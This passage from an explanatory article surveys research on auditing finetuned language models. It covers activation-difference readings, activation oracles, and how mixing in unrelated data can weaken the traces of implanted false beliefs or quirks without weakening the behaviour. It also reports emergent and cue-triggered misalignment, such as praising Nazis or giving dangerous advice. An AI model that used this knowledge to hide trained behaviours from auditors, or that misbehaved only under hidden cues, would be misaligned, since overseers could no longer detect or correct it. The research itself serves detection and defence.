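| Activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without the readings still had the model's normal replies to the same 20 prompts that the team used for steering. It did well on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly reveal that they are playing the game.

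A grade of 2 is a low bar, since for a false-fact model the agent only had to name the rough topic, such as baking. A grade of 4 required recovering about a quarter of the false claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. The readings therefore reveal the subject of the training much more reliably than its content. They also make the agent's skill matter less. A weaker agent that did not reason before answering succeeded 97% of the time with the readings and 12% without them.

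In five of the false-fact settings, the team replaced the reference model with the pretrained model that the chat model was built from. The difference between the two models then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false fact. The agent did about as well as before, so an auditor doesn't need the exact checkpoint from before the narrow finetuning and may be able to use a public ancestor of the model instead.

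The team compared three base models with their chat versions to see what traces chat training alone leaves. The readings were no more informative than the baselines, apart from a few Chinese phrases in one model that may or may not have been relevant. This result is less certain than the others because the team did not have the real chat training data and used a public chat dataset instead. Models finetuned to interpret medical, food or satellite images, a broader task than learning one false fact, fell in between. Their traces were faint, but the agent could sometimes still describe the training.

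### Testing the overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant bias towards the finetuning topic is a form of overfitting. If they are right, removing this bias should make the model worse at predicting the finetuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

To remove the lean, they ran the original and finetuned models side by side on the same text. In the finetuned model, they replaced only the part of each activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original:

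h_new = P · h_original + (I − P) · h_finetuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P is the projection onto the direction of δ, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and δ pointed along the first. If the original activation were (1, 2) and the finetuned one (4, 3), the new activation would be (1, 3), with the first number taken from the original activation and the second from the finetuned one.

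The causal effect of the bias is the loss after this replacement minus the loss before it, so a positive value means the bias helped the model predict the text. On the finetuning documents, the effect was clearly positive in Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and a small Llama 3.2 model. On general web text, it was negative in Qwen and Llama, so those two models predicted such text better without the bias.

Any interference with a model's activations could change its loss, so the team also replaced activations along 64 other directions for comparison. Each was the difference between the original model's activations at two random points in chat data, so the model probably uses it. Replacing activations along a direction picked at random might do little simply because the model hardly uses that direction. The replacements along the 64 comparison directions had effects close to zero in Qwen and Llama.

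The result for Gemma is unclear. Removing the bias slightly raised its loss on web text, which is the opposite of the prediction, but replacing activations along the comparison directions raised it by a similar amount. Minder and colleagues think that finetuning had shifted Gemma's activations so far that restoring any part of the original model's activations was disruptive. If so, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the bias on ordinary text. It still supports the other half of the explanation, because removing the bias hurt Gemma's predictions on the finetuning documents much more than the comparison did.

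The team also tried to prevent the bias towards the finetuning topic from forming by removing the five δ directions from the middle layer's activations throughout finetuning. The readings weakened only a little, and the agent's grades got worse in just one of three models. As long as the bias helps the model predict every training document, the model can apparently express it in some other direction, so changing the data looks like the more promising remedy.

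### An illustration with two offsets

A model with only two adjustable numbers shows how unrelated data could change the solution that training finds. The model is invented and far simpler than a transformer. Its output should be shifted by 1 on target text and by 0 on unrelated text. The offset b applies to all text, and the offset w applies only to target text. If p is the share of unrelated data, the loss is

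L = (1 − p)(b + w − 1)² + p·b²

Without unrelated data, p is 0 and only the sum of b and w matters. Both b = 1, w = 0 and b = 0, w = 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Here both numbers start at zero and the loss has the same slope for each, so they rise together and stop at 0.5. Half of the learned shift then appears on all text.

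For any p between 0 and 1, the loss reaches zero only at b = 0 and w = 1. The unrelated data penalises b, the offset that applies everywhere, but not w. When p is small, both offsets still rise towards 0.5 at first. Then b slowly falls to 0 while w rises to 1, with each step removing a fraction of b roughly equal to p times the learning rate. The table shows the two offsets for a learning rate of 0.1.

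| Unrelated share p | b after 100 steps | w after 100 steps | b after 1,000 steps | w after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 9% | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In this model, the average difference on random text would reflect b but not w. The behaviour on target text depends on b + w, which is at least 0.98 in every row. Mixing can therefore remove the trace without weakening the behaviour, because it turns a constant lean into one that depends on context.

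Shorter training without mixing would also shrink b, but it would shrink w by the same amount, so the trace could fade only as fast as the behaviour. The 1% row suggests why a share of unrelated data that protects general abilities may do little to weaken the traces. Training at 1% has the same endpoint as training at 50%, but a short run stops long before reaching it.

### Adding web text to the synthetic documents

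For the mixing experiment, Minder and colleagues used three models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B) and three false facts (about cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion, and the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS). They added between zero and 80,000 texts from C4 to the 40,000 synthetic documents, which were each about 500 tokens long.

The researchers repeated the readings and also measured how strongly each model favoured the false fact, averaging the results of three tests. In the first, the model chose between a true and a false answer. In the second, it answered an open question, and another model judged which version of the fact the answer fitted. In the third, it was given descriptions of two worlds, one where the false fact is true and one where it is false, and chose which was more likely to be real.

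At a ratio of 1:0.1, or 4,000 web texts, the readings were already much weaker. They had fallen to the level of the baselines in Llama, and they kept falling in Qwen and Gemma with more web text. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. At 1:2, steered replies were almost no closer to the finetuning data than the baselines were in all three models, though Patchscope still found some relevant tokens in Qwen.

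Llama's score for belief in the false facts dropped as its traces disappeared, so the traces may have disappeared partly because the model had learned less. The scores of Qwen and Gemma fell much less, which makes them better evidence that mixing can weaken a trace by more than it weakens the behaviour.

The mixed models also trained for longer, up to three times as many steps at 1:2. Minder and colleagues repeated the projection experiment on these models, and removing the bias raised the loss on the finetuning documents about half as much as in the unmixed models. Longer training had moved the mixed models further from the original, which should have made the removal more harmful, so they interpret the smaller effect as a real weakening of the bias. On web text, the removal now raised the loss slightly. They attribute this to the web text in the mixture, which would also have affected the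 average difference.

The effect had only halved, even though steering was close to its baseline. One possible reason is that the readings come from the first five tokens, where a model has hardly any context. In the two-offset illustration, w could not act at the first token, because there would be no context yet to show what kind of text it was. The loss would then be (1 − p)(b − 1)² + p·b², which is lowest at b = 1 − p. A model trained on a 1:2 mixture would keep a third of the lean there, since a third of its training texts were about the topic. The type of a real document is often clear within a few tokens, so the remaining lean should usually be smaller. But some trace at the start of a text may be unavoidable as long as the target share is high.

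The illustration also fits the team's finding that fewer synthetic documents, without any web text, weaken the readings and the belief together.

Mixing was less effective for another kind of finetuning, in which the team retrained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with and without ordinary chat from the public dataset UltraChat. The chat data weakened the readings, but an agent that used them still outperformed the one with fifty prompts and no readings. The models also remained misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers depended far more on the kind of bad advice than on whether the mixture included chat data. That rate was measured with general questions, which can miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

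All the results on false facts come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the experiments did not hold the strength of the belief constant across mixtures.

### How deep the implanted beliefs go

Llama's belief score dropped, so dilution may leave a model with only a shallow belief in the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models believe what they learn from synthetic documents. They checked whether a model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it, defends it under pressure, and represents it in its activations as it does true statements.

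In their standard recipe, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on a 1:1 mixture of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web texts. They started every synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model was not trained to predict. They used this recipe to implant 24 false facts of varying plausibility. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The more plausible beliefs mostly held when the researchers told the model that it had been finetuned on something false, and when a second model argued against the beliefs for four turns. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were much more fragile.

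Half of the training texts in all of these runs were unrelated web text, so deep belief can form despite a 50% share of it, at least in a large model and for claims that are not absurd. The runs alone don't show whether the beliefs would have been deeper without it. To test this, Slocum and colleagues compared the full recipe with simpler versions. They conclude that neither the web text nor the marker strongly affects the depth of belief.

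Both did affect how readily the models brought up the fact. After training on synthetic documents alone, a model would sometimes mention its false fact when asked a distantly related question. In one example, a model brought up the ALS drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Some models could also say what they had recently been finetuned on. They named the implanted fact about as often when it was described as true in the question as when it was described as false, which suggests that the topic was simply prominent in their processing. Adding web text at 1:1 reduced these mentions, and the marker reduced them further.

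The marker's effect fits the two-offset illustration. Because the marker identifies the kind of text from the first token, the model no longer has to favour the topic everywhere. Slocum and colleagues similarly explain that a constant bias towards the false fact helps the model predict the synthetic documents, because so many of them begin with that fact, whereas the marker lets the model tie the fact to a cue.

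They also examined activation differences in Qwen3 1.7B, averaged over 2,000 web texts and six false facts. Cutting the number of synthetic documents weakened both the traces and the model's belief in the false facts. When they instead kept 8,000 synthetic documents and added increasing amounts of web text, the traces weakened but the belief remained. This greatly increased computing time.

This agrees with Minder and colleagues' finding that the belief weakened much less in the same Qwen model than in Llama. The two models are similar in size, so size alone does not explain the difference. The plausibility of the fact and the number of documents probably matter as well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, beliefs typically formed with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more. For a plausible fact, 40,000 documents is well above that range, so the belief can weaken somewhat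 before it fails, but there is less margin for an implausible fact.

Slocum and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty when training a small Qwen3 model on a mixture, to keep its predictions on the web texts close to the original model's. With a very large weight, between 100 and 1,000, the penalty made the model mention the fact less often and only slightly reduced its belief in the fact, but it worked less well than the marker.

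### Traces that mixing leaves behind

Every agent failed at 1:1 because of the particular tools it used. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) tested mixtures up to 1:2 with another method, which outperformed the activation readings at every ratio. Minder and Dumas worked on both papers, so the comparison uses the same type of agent and grading.

Diff Mining uses the model's output scores instead of its activations. It runs about 1,000 general texts through the original and finetuned models and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose scores finetuning raised the most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. A token such as "cake" can top the count if finetuning raised its score slightly in thousands of places, even where it is far from the model's top predictions, as it might be in a passage about tax law.

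The activation readings need a stronger signal because the topic must dominate the average activation difference before Patchscope can identify it or steering can elicit it. Kocher and colleagues found that the counted tokens were more often relevant than those from the activation readings, and that agents given the counts described the finetuning better. Mixing therefore makes the model's lean toward the topic undetectable with activation readings at ratios where token counts still reveal it. The newer counting method is also easier to apply because it needs only the output scores of two models that share a tokenizer.

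Kocher and colleagues also grouped together raised tokens that tend to co-occur. In a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. So training data can leave traces of its format as well as its topic.

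The wording of the training documents can also make an implanted fact easier to detect. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often led it to reveal the implanted fact. Their synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the models had apparently learned to associate the fact with being unexpected. Adding web text to the mixture doesn't change the wording of those documents. Slocum and colleagues advise people who build test models to make sure the documents don't describe the fact as surprising.

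Other auditors look for traces in the weights. One method subtracts the original weights from the finetuned ones and finds the directions of greatest change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that earlier work had never compared this method with activation differences. Even if a mixture removes the constant shift in activations on random text, the model still has to store the new behaviour somewhere in its weights, so a weight-based search might find traces that activation differences miss.

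## A test of mixing in models matched for behaviour

In the false-fact experiment of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing web text into the training data weakened the traces, but some models also learned the fact less strongly. Mixing may therefore make a behaviour harder to detect, or it may only weaken the behaviour itself. Szablewski and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by comparing mixed and unmixed models that show a behaviour about equally often. The October 2026 revision of their study covers 61 directly trained models and 96 trained on other models' replies. Among models matched this way, mixing sometimes made a behaviour harder to detect and sometimes easier.

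### Three behaviours and seven training methods

All the models have about a billion parameters and start from either OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have published its whole training pipeline and data, or Google's Gemma 3 1B. Each finetuned model learned one of three behaviours: false cake-baking tips, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is the military. There are eight false tips, such as using butter straight from the freezer. A passing mention of pasta doesn't count as a preference for Italian food.

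Six of the seven training methods start after the model's ordinary training has ended. They use three kinds of target data, each on its own and in a 1:1 mixture with unrelated data:

- Documents, such as news articles, advertisements and CVs, that contain the behaviour indirectly. The model learns to predict their text.
- Demonstrations, which are prompts with replies that show the behaviour.
- Preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt, with the behaviour only in the preferred one.

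The unrelated data were web text for the documents and general chat for the other two. The seventh method puts the target data into an earlier stage of training.

Preference pairs need a different loss from the other two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − ln( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly a given change counts. The loss depends only on how much the preferred reply's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. In the cake pairs, the replies differ in a single tip, so a general bias towards baking makes both more likely and does not lower the loss. In the submarine pairs, only the preferred reply mentions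 submarines, so a constant bias towards submarines does lower it. How much the training rewards a constant bias therefore depends on how the pairs were written, even before any mixing.

### Equal expression rates

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 60% of relevant replies, and an auditor identifies it in 50% of attempts. After mixing, the model shows the behaviour in only 20% of relevant replies, and the auditor succeeds in only 20% of attempts. An unmixed model with less training might have been just as hard to audit, so the drop in the auditor's success may not be due to mixing itself. Conversely, if a team trains the mixed model for longer and the behaviour becomes stronger, the extra strength can cancel a real effect of mixing. AuditBench, another collection of test models, also varies the training method but does not match expression rates.

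Szablewski and colleagues measured the expression rate on 435 prompts that should trigger the behaviour, with a language model judging one reply to each. They matched the models on a separate set of prompts. On the final test, nearly all were within six percentage points of the model trained by the seventh method. The cake models trained on documents were slightly weaker.

The rates were about 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines, so the models are matched within each behaviour but not between behaviours. The untrained OLMo model already mentioned submarines in 21% of its replies on military subjects, compared with a rate of 3% for the other two behaviours. It is harder to tell whether a reply favours a cuisine than whether it contains the word "submarine", and the judge agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time on Italian food, compared with 99% on the other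 two behaviours.

Matching the rates required training the models differently. The table shows the eight comparisons between unmixed and mixed OLMo models. The figures for mixed models include only half the examples they saw, because the other half were unrelated.

| Behaviour and target data | Expression rate, unmixed | Expression rate, mixed | Target examples seen, unmixed | Target examples seen, mixed | Learning rate of mixed run |
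|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 23.4% | 24.4% | 960 | 720 | same |
| Cakes, demonstrations | 30.6% | 29.0% | 3,584 | 3,360 | same |
| Cakes, preference pairs | 28.5% | 29.7% | 2,688 | 6,752 | same |
| Italian food, documents | 11.5% | 14.0% | 224 | 576 | 2 times higher |
| Italian food, demonstrations | 11.3% | 9.2% | 1,632 | 1,952 | same |
| Italian food, preference pairs | 14.5% | 12.9% | 2,560 | 128 | 10 times higher |
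| Submarines, demonstrations | 75.2% | 76.6% | 1,040 | 1,520 | same |
| Submarines, preference pairs | 74.9% | 77.5% | 368 | 320 | same |

In five of the eight rows, the mixed and unmixed models were trained at the same learning rate, and their numbers of target examples are within 50% of each other. Adding as much unrelated data as target data hardly changed how many target examples these models needed, as one would expect if the number of target examples determines whether a simple behaviour is learned. The other three rows compare quite different training runs. The mixed Italian-food model trained on preference pairs saw a twentieth as many target examples as its unmixed partner, in smaller batches and at ten times the learning rate. Any difference in how easily the behaviour can be detected in those two models could come from the learning rate.

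The team left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because these models partly revealed the behaviour in their ordinary replies, so a ninth comparison is missing.

### Asking an oracle about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model. An auditor inserts activations, or differences between activations, into the oracle and asks in plain language what information they contain. With the logit lens, the auditor instead reads a list of likely tokens. The technique's developers had used it to recover secret words from models trained to play a guessing game.

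Szablewski and colleagues made the task harder by assuming that the auditor does not know what to look for. They ran 20 prompts, none related to the behaviour, through the trained model and a reference model, and took the differences between their activations at two of OLMo's 16 layers. They gave these differences to the oracle one token at a time, in segments and as whole sequences, with ten generic wordings of the question. Each prompt produced 50 descriptions. An investigator, also a language model, read the descriptions from five prompts and guessed what the model had been finetuned to do. It made 240 guesses for each trained model.

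Two judges scored every guess. One checked only whether it named the right topic, while the other applied stricter criteria specific to the behaviour. Oracle accuracy is the average of their verdicts at the layer with the better result. If the investigator always found a model's topic but always missed its exact behaviour, the accuracy would be 50%, so an accuracy of 40% does not mean that four in ten guesses were fully correct.

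The descriptions are noisy, so an investigator could name the military by chance. To measure how often this happens, the team applied each judge to models with a different behaviour. For example, if the submarine judge approves a guess about a cake model, that is a false alarm. The resulting noise floor is an upper estimate of the score a model without the behaviour would get. For the oracles, it was between 2.7% and 6.4% at the earlier layer, mostly because of one prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines, and zero at the later layer.

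The floor matters more for weaker tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. When the team tried them on unrelated prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the floor, with 6.2% relevant features against a floor of 5.7%. A ranking of the other eleven would mostly reflect noise, and the team left the method out of its main results.

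### Detection after mixing

Oracle accuracy fell substantially in two of the eight comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four. Mixing at 1:1 therefore does not reliably make a test model harder for an oracle to read.

Some of the unchanged results are weaker evidence than others that mixing does not conceal a behaviour, because accuracy cannot fall much if it starts near zero, and the cake models were generally hard to read. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the 240 guesses reuse the same 20 prompts and the team picked the better layer afterwards. Even so, the two increases in accuracy are hard to reconcile with the idea that unrelated data always conceals a behaviour.

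The logit lens shows a clearer effect for submarines. The team measured the share of the lens's output probability that went to words related to the behaviour. At the last layer, mixing cut this share from 69% to 16% in the models trained on demonstrations and from 21% to 10% in those trained on preference pairs. All four models mentioned submarines in about three quarters of relevant replies, so a weaker behaviour can't explain the fall. For the cake models trained on documents, the share fell only from 2.4% to 2.1%. For Italian food with preference pairs, it rose from 0.1% to 1.9% at the second-to-last layer, but the learning rates in this comparison differed tenfold.

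Judging by the oracle and the logit lens, mixing can weaken the traces of a behaviour without weakening the behaviour itself. Whether it does depends on the behaviour, the kind of target data and the tool. Steering gave too few clear readings to support a conclusion.

### Target data inside ordinary training

The seventh method, integrated training, is meant to imitate a behaviour that a model picks up by accident during development. After learning to follow instructions, OLMo 2 1B had a stage of preference training on about 378,000 pairs. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage with a small part of the data changed. They rewrote preferred replies about food to favour Italian dishes (a target share of 1.2%), added pairs about the military from other datasets for the submarine behaviour (1.8%), and generated new pairs about cakes (2.4%). Gemma's own post-training data are not public,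 so they gave the Gemma models an extra stage of training on OLMo's pairs.

A target share of under 2.5% still amounts to thousands of examples. The integrated OLMo models were trained on roughly 4,500 target pairs about Italian food, 7,000 about submarines and 9,000 about cakes. The unmixed models trained afterwards on preference pairs had fewer, between 368 and 2,688. Yet the integrated models' behaviours were usually among the least readable. The submarine model had the highest expression rate of its group, at 80.5%, but words about submarines had only 3.4% of the probability in its last-layer logit lens. For Italian food, however, the integrated model did not rank lowest on the logit lens.

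The other changes made by general preference training cannot fully explain why the behaviour was hard to detect. The main comparisons used the same reference for every model, a checkpoint from before preference training, so the activation differences of the other six kinds of model also include the effects of that stage. When the team used a reference that had gone through ordinary preference training, the oracle and steering results were often similar, but the logit lens results changed considerably.

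A more likely reason is that target data never dominated the training. A batch of 128 pairs held only two or three target pairs on average, so nearly every update also had to suit unrelated prompts. The two-offset illustration, where b is the part of the learned shift that applies to all text, shows how much this could matter. With equal parts of target and unrelated data and a learning rate of 0.1, b rises to about 0.29 within eight steps and is still 0.20 after twenty. With a target share of 2%, it never exceeds 0.02. A short run on a 1:1 mixture may therefore stop while much of this constant shift remains, whereas integrated training may never build one up. The steps of such a small model don't correspond to real training steps, but many of the mixed runs in the table were short, and the shortest took 16 steps.

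The unrelated pairs in integrated training were also the ones that OLMo's developers had used, and the rewritten food pairs kept their original prompts and rejected replies, so there was less foreign material from which a model could pick up a distinctive format. But integrated training changes the target share, the stage, the length of training and often the learning rate at once. The study has no run after ordinary training with a 2% target share, which would help to show whether the timing matters or only the dilution.

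### Learning from another model's replies

In distillation, a student model trains on replies that a teacher model wrote to a set of prompts. Szablewski and colleagues used the test models as teachers and clean models as students. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and Gemma teachers with OLMo students, because a student that starts from the same model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from replies that seem unrelated to those traits. They again trained each student until its expression rate was close to its teacher's.

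Oracle accuracy was much lower for the distilled student models (16.3%) than for the directly trained ones (41.1%). This gap is more consistent than any effect of mixing.

The training data may explain this. The teachers answered prompts about the relevant subject, and the team kept the replies that did not show the behaviour. An Italian-food teacher showed its preference in about one reply in eight, so most of the food replies its student trained on did not show it. Direct demonstrations show the behaviour in every reply, so a model trained on them ends at a rate of 12% only if training stops early, while it is still pushing the rate towards 100%. The student can reach 12% by matching its data, and a constant lean towards Italian food would make it worse at predicting most of those replies.

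Chat about other subjects penalises a bias towards Italian dishes only outside the topic of food, while ordinary food replies also penalise it within that topic. This argument is weaker for the submarine behaviour, because its teachers showed the behaviour in most of their replies. Nobody has tested the argument by varying how many of the teacher's replies show the behaviour.

Distillation did not always have this effect. The team also used teachers with no special training, which showed the behaviour only because the prompt instructed them to. Their students, which never saw that instruction, were easier for the oracle to read than students of trained teachers. But the prompted teachers also showed the behaviour in up to 12.5% of their replies on unrelated subjects, and some of their students revealed it in ordinary replies, so this comparison is not a clean test of distillation.

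The students provide another test of mixing. Half of them also trained on their teacher's replies to general chat prompts, mixed 1:1 with the target replies. This lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 percentage points for students of one type of teacher and raised it by 9.8 points for students of another. The effect of mixing was still inconsistent, even though both halves of the mixture came from the same teacher and so had the same style, unlike in the direct comparisons.

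### Why the two studies disagree

Minder and colleagues found a strong effect of mixing at a 1:1 ratio, but Szablewski and colleagues found no reliable effect at the same ratio. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results disagree.

The first is that Minder and colleagues held the number of target documents constant, while Szablewski and colleagues held the expression rate roughly constant. When a mixed model needed more target examples to reach the same rate, as it did with the cake preference pairs, the extra training may have restored traces that mixing had weakened.

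The amount of training differed even more. Both studies implanted false cake-baking facts with synthetic documents, and their target data overlapped in part. The models in the earlier study trained on 40,000 documents, while the OLMo models in the later one trained on 960 without mixing and 720 with it. Minder and colleagues showed that fewer documents leave weaker traces, so the later models may have had little bias for mixing to remove. However, Szablewski and colleagues changed all the weights during finetuning, while most of the earlier models used LoRA. This difference works in the opposite direction, since Minder and colleagues had found slightly stronger traces after full finetuning.

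The studies also used different tools on different text. The earlier readings came from the middle layer at the start of web pages, where a constant shift in activations should be easiest to see. The later study read activations from chat prompts and replies. In its models, the logit lens found little at the middle layer and much more in layers near the end. An oracle that reads whole sequences may also pick up changes that cancel out in an average over thousands of web pages.

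Finally, Minder and colleagues got their strong result by diluting documents with web text, while six of the eight later comparisons used chat data. Chat data also worked less well in Minder and colleagues' own models trained on harmful advice. The two studies' results for chat data therefore differ less than their headline results.

Weaker learning probably explains part of the earlier drop, especially in Llama, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the belief weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma. Results from the submarine models also suggest another cause, since mixing weakened their logit lens readings even at a matched expression rate. However, the belief score does not measure expression rate, because the questioner always raises the subject. A model could keep the same score while bringing up the fact less often on its own.

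To measure how much weaker learning contributes to weaker traces, researchers could train the false-fact models at several mixing ratios and save copies throughout training. They would measure the strength of the belief and of the traces in each copy, then plot traces against belief, with one curve per ratio. If the curves coincided, mixing would weaken traces only as much as it weakens learning. If the curves for mixed models were lower, mixing would also weaken the traces of equally strong beliefs. Running the oracles and the older readings on the same copies would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tools. Szablewski and colleagues propose a similar extension of their own work, with several matched expression rates for each behaviour instead of one.

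### Small models and repeated chat data

Models with a billion parameters can learn to mention submarines, but they are probably too small for sophisticated deception or deliberate underperformance. The three behaviours are also harmless by design. A trait that conflicts with a model's safety training or involves planning might leave stronger or different traces, and these experiments don't show which.

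Around 36% of the chat dataset that the team used for mixing consisted of duplicates, so more varied data might have weakened the traces more. The duplication affects the six comparisons with demonstrations and preference pairs, but not the two with documents, which were mixed with web text. The study also tested only the 1:1 ratio, so it cannot show whether more unrelated data would have had a more consistent effect.

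Most of the comparisons use one model of each kind. The team retrained only the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders, and the readings changed little. But those models were already hard to read, so the repeats are weaker evidence of how much a strong reading might vary. Models with equal expression rates can also differ in other behaviour. Two cake models can both reach 30% with different tips from the list of eight, and an investigator may find some tips easier to recognise than others.

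Changing the source of the target data had a more consistent effect than mixing. The team retrained most of the submarine models on newly generated examples instead of examples adapted from existing datasets. At similar expression rates, the models trained on generated examples were consistently harder to read, though the margin varied widely. A builder who reports only a test model's mixing ratio therefore omits the source of the target data, which may matter more.

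## Misaligned behaviour that appears only in contexts resembling the training data

The submarine models showed their habit only on military subjects, but harmful training data can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject the data covers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. A version finetuned on secure answers to the same requests did not show it.

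The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions selected for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. They replicated the GPT-4o result with a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences, and compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. Only two of 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

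When misalignment appeared, it came late in training. Stopping at the last checkpoint before it appeared avoided misalignment on the standard test, and by then the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. Under adversarial prompts, however, the early-stopped version of one of the two models that consistently became misaligned behaved much like the fully trained version.

The same doubt applies to mixing harmless chat into the training data, the defence that worked best for Kaczér and colleagues. A model that no longer gives misaligned answers to general questions may still give them when prompts resemble the harmful training data.

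### A warning inside the model at a 5% share

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of secure and insecure code, and separately on mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health advice. On 44 general prompts, the code models showed mild misalignment when 75% of the answers were insecure. For health advice, 25% wrong answers was enough. Every dataset had 6,000 examples, so the number of bad examples rose with their share, from 1,500 at 25% to 4,500 at 75%, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the share. Insecure code also caused less misalignment than bad advice when no good answers were mixed in, which may be why it needed a larger share.

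The OpenAI researchers then looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most after finetuning on bad data, and strengthened or weakened them one at a time to see which changed the model's behaviour. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

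In the mixtures, this feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

A developer who finetunes models on outside data could use such a feature as an early warning. If its activation rises after a trial run, the data are worth checking more closely, even if the model passes its behavioural tests. The feature does not identify the examples responsible, and the team found it by starting from misbehaviour they already knew about. When the team ranked features using only the finetuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might have noticed it, but the team did not test whether this would work for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

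It is also uncertain whether one internal signal covers every kind of bad data. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o models, the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, including those trained on code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, however, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used another method, extracting a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each of several finetuned models. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. A developer should therefore test an internal signal against several kinds of bad data in the model it will monitor.

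The other option is to read the data. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 100 would contain no bad ones only about 0.6% of the time, so spot checks work far better here than for finding a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus. However, subtly wrong advice is hard to recognise. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model with search tools for this task. The model estimates how common each problematic pattern is, and looks for words, formats or topics that occur with odd answers but not with normal ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that methods for tracing behaviour back to training data can find them. The most damaging examples differ between models, so a list made for one model may not work for another.

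### Poisonous recipes and sea-themed questions

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether some misalignment remains when harmful training data is mixed with other data. They use "conditional misalignment" to mean misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data.

Their first dataset contained recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe included a poisonous ingredient, while the other recipes were safe. The harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the mixture. After finetuning GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1, the team asked each model eight open questions in two versions, one ordinary and one with a reference to the sea or fish. Another language model graded 100 answers to each. The team discarded any answer that was itself a recipe, so that a poisonous recipe would not count as broad misalignment.

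With a 20% share of harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The researchers highlight three of the sea-themed versions:

| Ordinary question | Sea-themed addition | Misaligned, ordinary | Misaligned, sea-themed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical figures for a dinner party | a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
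| Feeling bored | on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

These rates, including the 1.4%, are low, but they are informative because the questions differ in a few harmless words and the training data contained no examples about money, history or boredom. The same model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment do badly on this test.

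GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to contexts resembling the training data. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions at any share of harmful data, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 misbehaved on several of them when harmful recipes made up 10% of the data, and on more of them at 30%.

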